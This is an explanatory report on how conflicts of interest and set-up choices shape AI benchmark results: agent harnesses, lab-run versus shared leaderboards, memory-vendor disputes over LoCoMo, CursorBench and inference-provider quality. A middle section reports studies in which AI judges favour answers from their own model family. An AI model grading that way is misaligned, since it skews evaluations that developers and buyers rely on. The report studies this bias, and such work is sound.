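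On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of the outcomes, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model altered 26%. On the 445 easier tasks, the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model. The larger gaps went in both directions for OpenCode. It was 8 to 9 points behind its competitors with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. On the easier tasks, those two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same DeepSeek model. This study is the best evidence that the harness effect is usually small, because it is the only one here that systematically used reruns as a yardstick.

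*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on a revised version of that benchmark. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Because variance is measured in squared units, the typical difference between models was about three times the typical difference between harnesses. A harness can still help one model and hurt another when its average effect is close to zero.

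Yao and colleagues looked for such pairings by running ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks drawn from ordinary office and software work. Nine of the models scored 5 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Codex, OpenAI's own harness, gave OpenAI's three models no advantage, as each scored one to two points lower in it than the formula above predicts. On a further 26 tasks involving images and other media, Kimi K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, though with so few tasks and one run each, the exact gap is uncertain.

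The type of task may explain why Li and colleagues found larger effects than Liu and Han. Liu and Han mainly tested well-known harnesses on bug fixes, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than 90% of the larger set. Terminal-Bench 4 tasks can run for hours, so a missing time limit or a lost response is more likely to ruin an attempt.

Harness choice can affect cost much more than score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by no more than 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The pass rates are approximate, since two tables in the paper give figures for them that differ by up to 4 points. Liu and Han found much smaller cost differences, from under 10% to about fourfold, depending on the model.

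### Labs' own harnesses against shared ones

Public leaderboards often list one model under many harnesses. Gorinova and colleagues reproduce nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6, which range from 58% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, to 79.8% in ForgeCode. They work for Tessl, a company that builds tools for coding agents, so they have an interest in showing that such tools matter. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex on the same leaderboard. Agent makers can tune their products to a public test, so these differences may be larger than buyers would see in their own work.

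Three organisations have made more controlled comparisons. The Terminal-Bench team ran every entry on its Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard itself, and tested several models both in their makers' harnesses and in its own, Terminus 2. The Center for AI Safety used Terminus 2 for SWE-Bench Pro and checked three OpenAI models in Codex. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, uses mini-SWE-agent as the shared harness for its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard and also lists a few models in other harnesses.

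| Benchmark | Model | Lab's own harness | Shared harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 54.7% | 50.5% | +4.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 50.7% | 38.3% | +12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 52.1% | 37.4% | +14.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
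| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.8% | 88.6% | −2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 82.6% | −6.2 |

The lab's own harness did better in eight of the eleven comparisons, but GPT-5.5 scored 5 points higher with Codex on one benchmark and 6 points lower on another. Different settings may explain part of the drop. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 spent under two minutes on each task in Codex and seven minutes in mini-SWE-agent, at about twice the cost. A faster, cheaper product can look worse on a leaderboard that ranks only accuracy. Li and colleagues also found that Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

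These differences are large enough to change which model comes first. By the labs' own figures, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, 57.7% to 53.4%. When the Center for AI Safety ran both in Terminus 2, Claude won, 56.7% to 50.5%. Switching GPT-5.4 to Codex recovered only 4.2 of the 7.2 points it had lost, so something else in OpenAI's set-up also mattered. That may have been access to the answers, which the Center restricted by hiding each project's change history and blocking GitHub. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the ranking of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 also reverses when they move from their own harnesses to Terminus 2, but both gaps are within the margin of error.

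### When the scorer is an AI model

The scorer, like the rest of the harness, can favour a model. Even automatic tests can go wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports 13 attempts in which the grader crashed because the agent had rebuilt part of a program with a different version of a tool from the one the grader used. The risk of favouritism is greater when another AI model does the grading, because it may favour its own maker's models.

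Measuring a judge's bias is difficult because the answers it prefers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing different judges' opinions of the same answers. The study collected 9,312 judgments using models from four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No model judged its own answers, so when a judge assessed answers from its own family, they came from a different model. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of its support when it compared them with others, while judges from the other families gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points, although the Yi judge's figure seems impartial on its own.

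All four families showed this preference, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, averaging 6.7. On Arena's scale, moving from 50% of the votes to 56.7% is worth about 47 points. Familiarity may be the cause. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The models were small or fairly old by late 2026, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current judges.

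*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, also reports that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the blind comparisons that protect a leaderboard from biased human voters offer little protection from biased AI judges. Not every judge favours its own family, though. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on Qwen than the other judges were. In Bansal and Maini's experiment, GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about which of two models was better. Together, these results are a good reason to use judges from several companies.

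Arena recently gave an AI judge a larger role in a leaderboard that ranks agents by how they behave in users' real sessions, including how well they handle the command line. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), on 12 October Arena began using an AI judge instead of simple rules to decide whether a command had failed through the agent's own mistake. The old rules had counted harmless results, such as a search that found nothing, as failures and had missed some real errors. On the same day, Arena stopped scoring how quickly a model recovered from an error and began scoring how often it made one.

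Both changes are sensible, and Arena announced them openly. It also said that many models had shifted. But because it made both changes at once, readers of the announcement can't tell how much of the movement came from the judge. Arena also didn't say there which company's model does the judging. Family preference may be weaker here, because deciding whether a command failed depends less on taste than choosing the better essay. Arena could test this by giving the same sample of commands to judges from several labs and calculating the interaction residuals.

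Arena has corrected for a similar effect among human voters. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models partway through. It found that a model had an advantage if the earlier answers in the chat came from the same maker's models. In May, Arena added a term to its Bradley–Terry calculation that estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores.

### A common harness or each maker's best?

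The SWE-bench team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent for one of its rankings, because it wants to compare the models themselves. Vals AI gives the same reason and concedes that a better harness might exist for any given model. With a common harness, a lab can't raise its score by building better software around the model, and outsiders can repeat the test more easily.

But identical conditions may suit one model better than another. Vals AI gives models only the command line in its test, and notes that those that do well tend to be good at using it. A lab that trained its model on different tools may have a legitimate complaint. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

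The alternative is to let every lab use its best harness. This is closer to what customers buy, since someone who pays for Codex uses OpenAI's model with OpenAI's tools. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists results for combinations of model and agent for this reason, and Vats and Golev want leaderboards to rank such pairs. But a lab's score then also reflects the engineering time it spent on the test. A lab can also try several harnesses and report the highest score, which is best-of-N selection again. If four harnesses are equally good and luck gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

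Custom harnesses may also improve scores on new tasks by less than the largest reported gaps suggest. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with a single shared harness, this raised the share of perfectly completed tasks by about 2.6 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points. A well-chosen shared harness was therefore only a modest handicap in their tests, though a harness that is badly connected to the benchmark can lower scores severely. Liu and Han point out that in the work behind *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

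Researchers with no product in the ranking can also give one harness an advantage. Li and colleagues assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves because it had no ready-made version for these tests. On two benchmarks, they had it tell the model before each step how much time was left, but they did not add this reminder to the other harnesses. On one of the two, openJiuwen came first with four of the five models. The reminder may have had little to do with this result, but the researchers disclosed it, so others can check.

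A leaderboard could avoid choosing a single winner by running every model in two or three shared harnesses, repeating the runs and listing the makers' own harnesses separately. Gorinova and colleagues propose a cheaper version, in which every submission names the model, harness version, environment and dataset version, and includes at least one test that changes something other than the model. Arena has partly done this by adding "codex-harness" to the names of two OpenAI entries on its coding leaderboard. It listed GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on 10 July 2026, three weeks before it added the model without that label. Its changelog from May to October shows no similarly labelled entry for another lab's harness.

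Labels matter most when the name on a leaderboard covers more than one model. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro does not accept images, so DeepSeek passes image requests to a different model, V4.1 Flash. Li and colleagues disclosed that this happened on four of the 99 tasks in one of their tests. Customers get the same substitution, so counting those tasks is fair if the leaderboard ranks services. If it ranks models, V4 Pro gets credit for another model's work, which could raise its score by as much as four points.

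## What happens when makers of agent tools rank their own products?

Companies that sell software for building agents often publish tests that compare their own products with their rivals'. The company running the test installs the rival's product, chooses its settings and loads the data, and a mistake at any step can lower the rival's score. In the best-documented case, three sellers of memory software published conflicting results on one benchmark, and their claims about a single product's score ranged from 58% to 84%.

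### Mem0 tests its rivals

A language model begins each session with no record of earlier ones. Memory software saves facts from a user's past conversations and adds the relevant facts to the prompt when the user asks a question. Mem0 and Zep sell this software to developers, and Letta sells a framework for building agents that manage their own memory.

LoCoMo, an academic benchmark from 2024, has ten long conversations between pairs of fictional people and 1,986 questions about them. Of these, 446 are adversarial, meaning the conversation doesn't contain the answer and the system should recognise this. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) left out the adversarial questions because the dataset supplied no correct answers for them. They ran Mem0 and its competitors ten times on the remaining 1,540 questions, and a language model marked the answers.

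| System | Score | Tokens given to the model per question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no memory software | 72.90% | 26,031 |
| Mem0 with graph memory | 68.44% | 3,616 |
| Mem0 | 66.88% | 1,764 |
| Zep | 65.99% | 3,911 |
| Best ordinary text search | 60.97% | up to 512 |
| LangMem | 58.10% | 127 |
| ChatGPT's memory | 52.90% | 4,437 |

The paper's headline improvement of 26% is Mem0's relative gain over ChatGPT's memory, the weakest system in this table. The absolute difference is 14 percentage points. To test ChatGPT, the researchers pasted in each conversation, asked for memories with dates, and then used everything it had saved. Most of the memories had no dates, so ChatGPT scored only 22% on questions about time.

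The ordinary search was also at a disadvantage because it split each conversation into chunks and gave the model only the one or two that best matched the question. The researchers say they avoided a third chunk because three would cover the whole conversation. That is nearly true of their largest chunks, which had 8,192 tokens, but three of the 256-token chunks that worked best would have covered about 3%. *Leto* (2026), which introduces a competing memory system, reports that a search returning about 2,000 tokens scored 74.61%, higher than any of the memory products it compared.

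Mem0 claims in its abstract to beat every existing memory system in all four question categories, but in the paper's results Zep won one of them by 76.60% to 75.71%. The paper labels that category open-domain, probably by mistake. LoCoMo, the test used, has 841 questions about a single stated fact, 321 about time, 282 that combine several facts, and 96 open-domain ones. The paper's overall scores match its category scores to two decimal places if the column labelled open-domain holds the 841 single-fact questions. Zep therefore probably won the largest category, which makes up more than half the test.

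### Zep's rebuttal and Mem0's answer

In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep accused Mem0 of making three mistakes when testing Zep's software. Mem0 gave both speakers the role of user, in a structure designed for one user and an assistant, so the software probably treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. It also added dates to the text of the messages instead of using Zep's date field. Finally, it ran Zep's searches one after another instead of in parallel, which made Zep look slower but would not have changed its answers.

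The first two mistakes could well have hurt Zep's accuracy, especially on questions about time, where it scored 49%. An outsider could also easily make them. Mem0's paper says only that the team preserved timestamps "alongside conversational content", which is consistent with Zep's complaint.

Zep then made a mistake of its own. According to Atlan, a data-management company that has compared the two products, Zep first claimed 84%, Mem0 answered with 58.44%, and Zep revised its figure to 75.14%. In Mem0's reply, its co-founder Deshraj Yadav said Zep had wrongly counted the adversarial questions.

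A score of 58.44% is 900 correct answers out of 1,540. If Zep had answered all 446 adversarial questions correctly and added them to both the correct answers and the total, its score would have risen only to 68%. To reach 84%, it would have had to add about 394 correct adversarial answers while still dividing by 1,540. This is consistent with an arithmetic error, provided that Mem0 was rescoring the same answers. In a notice now on its post, Zep says it miscalculated the score.

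The two companies now leave out the same questions, but their figures for Zep's score still differ by almost 17 points, so the set-up must account for most of the gap. Better dates alone can't explain Zep's figure of 75.14%, because Zep would have had to answer 93% of the questions about time correctly to rise from 65.99% through those questions alone.

Zep also says it beats Mem0 by 10%, which is another relative figure. Its lead over Mem0's best version is 6.7 points. Zep took Mem0's score from Mem0's paper and did not rerun the product, so each score in the comparison comes from a company testing its own product.

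### Letta's file search

Letta questioned Mem0's claim to have run MemGPT, the research system Letta's founders had built, on the LoCoMo benchmark. In *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), Letta wrote that its researchers could see no way to load the data without substantially changing the code, and that Mem0 had not answered their questions.

Mem0 probably copied the MemGPT figures from earlier work and described this badly. Its paper lists MemGPT among systems that other researchers had already tested on LoCoMo, says that Mem0 selected from their results, and marks only A-Mem in that group as a rerun.

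Letta then ran its own test, in which it put each conversation into a file and gave an agent tools to search the file by meaning or by exact words. The agent had to start with a search and could keep searching until it answered. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the agent scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.5% Mem0 had published for its graph version. Letta concluded that an agent's skill with tools matters more than specialised memory software.

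That conclusion suits a company that sells an agent framework. Letta didn't rerun Mem0 either, and its post doesn't say which question categories it counted. Its "filesystem" was also more than a plain file, because Letta automatically indexes files so they can be searched by meaning. Even so, Letta's score of 74.0% is only about 17 questions better than the result Mem0 reported for pasting in the whole conversation. The test is decent evidence that LoCoMo doesn't require specialised memory software, but it does little to show that Letta's product is better than Mem0's.

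In an earlier announcement, Zep had itself claimed to beat MemGPT by 94.8% to 93.4% on a benchmark that MemGPT's developers had established. It took MemGPT's score from MemGPT's own paper. Mem0, in its comparison of the two products, notes that GPT-4 Turbo scored 98.2% on that test when it was just given the full conversation.

### What later tests found

Other companies and researchers have published their own LoCoMo results for these products. Most of them were promoting memory systems too.

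| Published by | Mem0 | Zep | Letta | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 | 66.9% | 66.0% | – | 72.9% |
| Memori Labs | 62.5% | 79.1% | – | 87.5% |
| *Leto*, 2026 | 67.9% | 41.4% | 51.4% | 74.4% |

Memori Labs' own product came first among the memory systems in its table, with 82.0%. The company scored Zep almost 17 points above Mem0, while *Leto* scored Mem0 26 points above Zep. Zep's three scores span 38 points, and Mem0's span about five.

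The amount of text that Zep supplied to the model probably explains much of this. In the *Leto* test it supplied an average of 479 tokens per question, about an eighth of what it supplied in Mem0's test. Mem0's comparison also reproduces six results that Zep published for different configurations of its product, ranging from 62% to 83%. Someone who wanted Zep to do badly could choose the lowest setting, but so could someone who wanted to save money or just kept the defaults. Letta's agent supplied only 55 tokens per question in the *Leto* test, which suggests that it searched the conversations less thoroughly than in Letta's own test.

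Mem0's 2025 score for its own product was about right, since a competitor's later test of Mem0 came within a point of it. The order of Mem0 and Zep remains uncertain, because the choice of settings can change Zep's score by more than the gap between them. For histories as short as LoCoMo's, giving the model the whole conversation usually produces more accurate answers than using either product. Memory software can still be faster. In Mem0's test, the slowest 5% of answers took more than 17 seconds with the whole conversation, but about 1.4 seconds with Mem0.

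None of this establishes that anyone cheated. The pattern can arise because each company knew its own software better than its rival's and had more reason to look for faults in a disappointing score for its own product than in one for a competitor's.

Researchers with no product to sell could settle more of the dispute, but the tests are slow. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports that a single LoCoMo run of MemGPT, Mem0 or Zep takes 11 to 23 hours and roughly 2,700 to 9,000 extra model calls. That was one reason its researchers left all three out of their main comparison.

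Some developers have been more cautious with their own results. *ZenBrain* (2026), which introduces another memory system, reports runs against Mem0 and Letta but warns that they "do not support a ranking". With one AI judge, there was no clear difference between ZenBrain and Letta, and with another, Letta was ahead. AutoMem, a small memory vendor, found that its scoring software had given it a "fake 100%" on the adversarial questions. It corrected the score to 95.74% and told readers about the error.

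### Old scores in new tables

Buyers often see these scores in comparison tables that other vendors compile later, and those vendors can choose which of the conflicting scores to use. *Memanto* (2026) lists Zep at 75.1%, which is Zep's corrected figure. Logica Mind, an open-source memory product, lists Zep at 66%, the figure from Mem0's paper.

*Memanto* also puts its own system 20.2 points ahead of Mem0. But its developers ran their final tests with Google's Gemini 3, while Mem0's score comes from tests with the much weaker GPT-4o mini. The answering model alone can change scores a lot. AutoMem notes that a memory system from Mastra, an agent framework maker, scored 84.23% with GPT-4o and 94.87% with GPT-5 mini. Those scores are from LongMemEval, a longer memory benchmark, so the effect on LoCoMo may differ.

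Vendors also mark answers differently. Hebb Mind, another competitor, scored 73.8% with a strict marking prompt and 77.9% with a more lenient one. Its software found a relevant session for 95.75% of the questions, but its final answers were right only about 77% of the time. A company that advertises its retrieval score next to its rivals' scores for final answers will look much better than it is. Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* criticises this sort of comparison in the case of MemPalace, which claimed 100% on LoCoMo.

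Even a fair comparison on LoCoMo would have limited value, because *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in the official answers to 99 of the 1,540 questions. For instance, one official answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation and its image caption mention only a red sports car. The audit also tested the usual AI judge with deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, and the judge accepted 63% of them, but it caught specific wrong names or dates about 89% of the time.

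A perfect system marked wrong on all 99 faulty questions would score about 93.6%. Zep now claims 94.7% on its *Agent memory built for production* page. If Zep used the original answers, it must have received credit on at least 17 of the faulty questions. A lenient judge could explain this without any misconduct by Zep, but a three-point lead over Mem0 means little when the marking is this unreliable.

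Zep says it tested its own product and Mem0's with the same prompts and judge. Yet its figures for Mem0's accuracy and context size, 91.6% and 6,956 tokens, are exactly the ones Mem0 had published, so Zep probably copied them. Hebb Mind reports it could not reproduce the 91.6% with Mem0's public test software, though Hebb Mind is also a competitor and used a different judge model.

Mem0 publishes its own ranking in *AI Memory Benchmarks*, updated in September 2026. The article contains good advice, including a warning that without public evaluation code a score is "a claim, not a result", but its tables are less even-handed. They list Mem0's 92.5% on LoCoMo above Zep's higher score, which they label "claimed". A later table labels Mem0's results "Verified" and Zep's "Not directly comparable", but the article doesn't say who verified Mem0's results and elsewhere calls them self-reported.

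Mem0 also cites a third-party test by ByteRover, another memory vendor, that put Zep at 75.1% and Mem0 at 66.9%. These figures match the scores Zep and Mem0 each published for themselves in their original dispute. ByteRover probably copied both. If so, Mem0 has mistaken Zep's own old result for independent evidence against Zep.

### CursorBench

Cursor tests models in its own coding agent, so it avoids the main problem in the memory dispute, which was having to set up a competitor's software. But the memory companies used a public benchmark, so their critics could find the errors. Nobody outside Cursor can do the same for CursorBench, because Cursor controls the tasks, harness and scorer needed to rerun it.

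Cursor has reasonable grounds for keeping the tasks private. Published tasks could end up in training data, and because the tasks come from users' coding sessions, releasing them could expose customers' code. Cursor could still publish the number of tasks, the mix of programming languages and the margin of error.

Ganhotra notes that Cursor's launch scores for its Composer 2.5 model came from "CursorBench v3.1 (Harder Tasks)". Harder tasks are useful once most models pass the old ones, but Cursor chose them while developing a model to be tested on them. Outsiders can't check whether the new selection helped Composer.

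Composer might have an advantage even with a neutral selection, because Cursor knows better than any other lab what its users ask for. If Cursor trained Composer on similar sessions, a high score could accurately reflect how well the model works in Cursor without being much evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has also taken first place.

### Tests built around the maker's product

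Some toolmakers rank models instead of competing tools, so they can't place a rival's tool below their own. The Letta Leaderboard tests how well different models manage memory, running all of them in Letta's own framework. The ranking is useful to Letta's customers, but a model poorly suited to Letta's tools may do better in another framework, as coding models do when they change harness.

Mem0's DolphinBench, by contrast, includes the company's own product. It has 600 tests in which an agent must use an office worker's simulated history to complete a task in imitations of apps such as Gmail and Notion. In one, the worker mentions a coffee preference in January, and weeks later the agent has to order a latte from the right shop. Mem0 checked that an agent could pass each test with the relevant history and would fail without it. This is a sensible check, and LoCoMo could have used something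 similar.

The top entry in September 2026 combined an agent called Hermes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Mem0's memory software, and completed 70.67% of the tasks. Mem0's check shows that the tests require memory, but not that the rival memory products had suitable settings, which was what was disputed on LoCoMo.

Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, made the tasks public in τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. This makes mistakes easier to find, such as the test examples that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team discovered in a TAU-bench harness. It also makes the tasks easier to train on, so Sierra accepted a greater risk of contamination.

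### What Iterate.ai disclosed

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), who work for Iterate.ai, ranked eleven outside systems and left out their company's own. They disclosed more than most vendors do. *IB²* describes 128 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. Software checks the answers against 987 fixed conditions, so no AI judge can favour models from its own family. When a request fails, whoever decides whether to repeat it can't see which answers were correct. The team published these procedures but kept the tasks private.

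Iterate.ai left its own products out of the ranking, so it could not rank itself favourably. It also disclosed the work's funding and costs, so readers know who paid for it. Readers still can't tell from these disclosures whether the tasks favour some of the outside systems over others, which could matter if Iterate.ai's software relies on one of the ranked models or competes with another.

The choice of tasks strongly influenced the ranking. Four of the seven task groups barely separated the six leading systems, and almost all of the differences came from database work and combining data across spreadsheet tabs. A company with different customers might have chosen other tasks and got a different ranking. Readers know this only because Stenstrom and colleagues reported it, and they can't inspect the tasks to judge whether the emphasis was fair.

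The team is also frank about the limits of its scores. It ran each configuration once, so it can't say how much a score would change on a second run. It sorts systems into five groups, putting together those whose results are too close to separate, and reports that two of the four boundaries between groups fail a stricter statistical test. It also cites a competing benchmark, OfficeQA Pro, where leading systems score far lower on nominally the same kind of document work.

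Even if Iterate.ai released the tasks, outsiders could not reproduce the result for one model, Qwen3.6-27B. The team withheld the name of the company that hosted it because that company's terms prohibit benchmarking.

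## How do inference providers measure themselves and each other?

Qwen3.6-27B, the model whose host Iterate.ai could not name, has open weights, so any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it. Inference providers that offer the same model compete openly on speed and price, but they also differ in quality, which is harder for buyers to notice. When Stenstrom and colleagues tested the same model through two providers, it scored 26.12 with one and 62.25 with the other. The first provider rejected requests with more than four images, and the second cut answers off at an eighth of the advertised length.

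### What a speed score measures

Comparisons of providers use five main measures.

- Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer.
- Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives after that.
- Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip produces for all its users together.
- Price is usually a charge per million tokens, often with different rates for the prompt and the answer.
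- Fidelity is how closely the provider's version behaves like the original model.

An answer of n tokens takes roughly T + n/s seconds, where T is the time to first token and s is the output speed in tokens per second. Suppose provider A starts after 0.2 seconds and sends 100 tokens per second, while provider B starts after 1.2 seconds and sends 200. A finishes a 150-token answer first, in 1.7 seconds against 1.95, but B finishes a 1,000-token answer first, in 6.2 seconds against 10.2. The two tie at 200 tokens, so whoever sets the answer length in a benchmark can determine which provider ranks as faster.

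Groq, a chip company that also hosts models, advertised more than 270 tokens per second for Meta's Llama 2 70B but averaged 185 on a benchmark with 150-token answers. Groq pointed out that the benchmark included the initial 0.22-second wait. At 270 tokens per second after that wait, a 150-token answer would average 193 tokens per second, close to the measured 185, so Groq's explanation is about right. A 1,000-token answer would average 255.

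The number of simultaneous users matters because a chip works more efficiently when it processes many requests together, although each user then waits longer for each token. In an example from *InferenceX Articles*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. If the chip cost $3 an hour, a million tokens would cost 14 cents at the slower speed and $4.17 at the faster one.

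The ranking of two systems can therefore depend on the measure. TileRT, software that serves one request at a time on Nvidia chips, gave its user 340 tokens per second in the same firm's tests, while a conventional system on newer Nvidia chips gave each user 154. But the conventional system was handling 12 requests at once, so it produced 240 tokens per second per chip, compared with TileRT's 160.

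Long prompts make caching important. A coding agent resends most of its conversation at every step, and a provider can save time by keeping its earlier calculations for the part that hasn't changed. In SemiAnalysis' recordings of coding agents, the median prompt has 140,000 tokens, and a perfect cache could supply a median of 99.2% of a prompt's tokens. If provider A reads 20,000 prompt tokens per second without a cache, and provider B reads 10,000 but has a perfect cache, A reads the first such prompt in 7 seconds and B takes 14. On the next step, A takes 7 seconds again and B takes about a tenth of a second.

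### How quality can fall while speed improves

A model's weights are billions of numbers, and a provider can store each one in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Generating a token for a single user of GLM-5, a large Chinese model, requires reading about 42 gigabytes of weights at 8 bits per number or 21 gigabytes at 4 bits. By SemiAnalysis' figures, a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips can read 64 terabytes per second, so going from 8 bits to 4 raises its theoretical limit from about 1,500 tokens per second to 3,000. Real speeds are far lower, but they also increase when there is less data to read.

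Storing numbers in fewer bits introduces rounding error. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values and a 4-bit number only 16, although providers reduce the error by scaling groups of numbers separately. A small error may not matter in a one-line reply, but it can make a long calculation go wrong.

A wrong chat template causes a different problem. Chat models are trained on conversations with special markers that show where each speaker begins and which tools are available. The template adds the same markers to a user's request. If it leaves one out, the model receives text unlike its training data and may ignore a tool or end its answer too soon, which also makes the answer arrive sooner.

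Providers need a tool-call parser as well. When a model wants to run a search, it writes the request as text, and the parser turns that text into structured data for the agent's software. If the parser misreads a bracket, the agent receives text it can't use and the search never runs. The tokens still arrive at full speed, so a benchmark that only times them won't detect the fault.

Such faults don't always start with the provider. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the tool-calling of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model on vLLM, which is open-source serving software. It recommends using copies of the model whose templates date from after a certain update. The templates come with the model, which suggests that some of the trouble was in the files Moonshot had released.

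### LLMPerf

Anyscale, which sold access to open models through its Endpoints service, released a speed-testing tool named LLMPerf in November 2023. In *Reproducible Performance Metrics for LLM inference*, Kadous, Huang and colleagues (2023) complained that providers published speed claims nobody could reproduce. They used the tool to compare Anyscale with two competitors, Fireworks and Perplexity, on Llama 2 70B. Their test requests averaged 550 tokens with 150-token answers, figures they rounded from the usage of Anyscale's own customers.

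Anyscale charged $1 per million tokens for both prompts and answers, while Fireworks charged $0.70 for prompt tokens and $2.80 for answer tokens. A thousand test requests cost 70 cents at Anyscale and about 81 cents at Fireworks. The prompts in the test were less than four times as long as the answers, and Fireworks would have been cheaper if they had been more than six times as long.

Anyscale's flat price was most attractive to customers with short prompts and long answers, so an honest average of their requests would tend to make Anyscale look cheap, and there is no need to suspect it of rigging the workload. Kadous and colleagues also reported a case where Anyscale cost more. With ten prompt tokens for every answer token, Fireworks cost 89 cents per million tokens and Anyscale cost $1. They also reported that Anyscale's lead in time to first token turned into a slight deficit as they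 sent more requests at once.

On 21 December Anyscale turned the tool into a public leaderboard, which it promised to update weekly. SourcePulse's *llmperf-leaderboard by ray-project* lists eight providers, including Amazon's Bedrock service, Together AI and Anyscale itself. Critics objected within a day. AI News' *Anyscale's Benchmark Criticisms* (2023) remarked that Anyscale "of course come out looking great" and reported that Vipul Ved Prakash of Together AI disputed the results. Critics wanted prices and throughput included, and argued that nobody should compare public services this way because a provider's speed depends on how busy it is at that moment.

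Anyscale had already conceded much of this in *Comparing LLM performance* (2023). It measured from a single location in Oregon, and it warned that a provider could delay the first token to make the rest seem to arrive faster. Because Anyscale published its code, competitors could check the measurements, but they could still dispute whether the workload was fair. Sanchez-Brizuela (2024), writing for Unify, another company in the business, objected that static tables cannot describe services whose speed keeps changing.

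Groq's 185 tokens per second came from this leaderboard and was at least three times the speed of any other provider there, including Anyscale. Anyscale published these results even though a competitor beat it, which counts against the idea that it rigged them. By then, though, the gap would have been hard to hide.

The project did not last long. Anyscale folded Endpoints into its broader platform in June 2024, so it had less reason to maintain a ranking of such services. In April 2025, the software index ecosyste.ms showed that LLMPerf's code had last changed the previous December.

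### Do the copies match the original?

LLMPerf had the model convert numbers written as words into digits as a simple check that it was working. Almost any working copy would pass. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis used a harder test, the questions from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. It ran the test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through eleven providers, 32 times with each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the median scores.

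Six providers scored 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 questions. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80% and CompactifAI 36.7%. Each score is the median of 32 runs, so chance might explain a difference of one question but not Azure's shortfall of four.

A Microsoft employee soon confirmed that the cause was an old version of vLLM. It ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort, so every request to Azure used the medium setting, even though Artificial Analysis had asked for high. Less reasoning usually means fewer tokens, so a customer who looked only at response times might have thought Azure was doing well. Microsoft fixed the fault, and within days Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

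CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, claimed in a press release that they "retain original accuracy" while running 4 to 12 times faster. Willison thinks the compression helps explain CompactifAI's score of 11 correct answers out of 30. If so, this is the clearest case of a provider advertising speed without mentioning the loss in quality.

Other gaps took longer to close. In the blog post *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner, a software developer, reports that Amazon's Bedrock trailed the leading provider by 6.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and by different amounts on two other tests. A different provider came first on each of the three tests, which suggests the order among the leaders was mostly luck.

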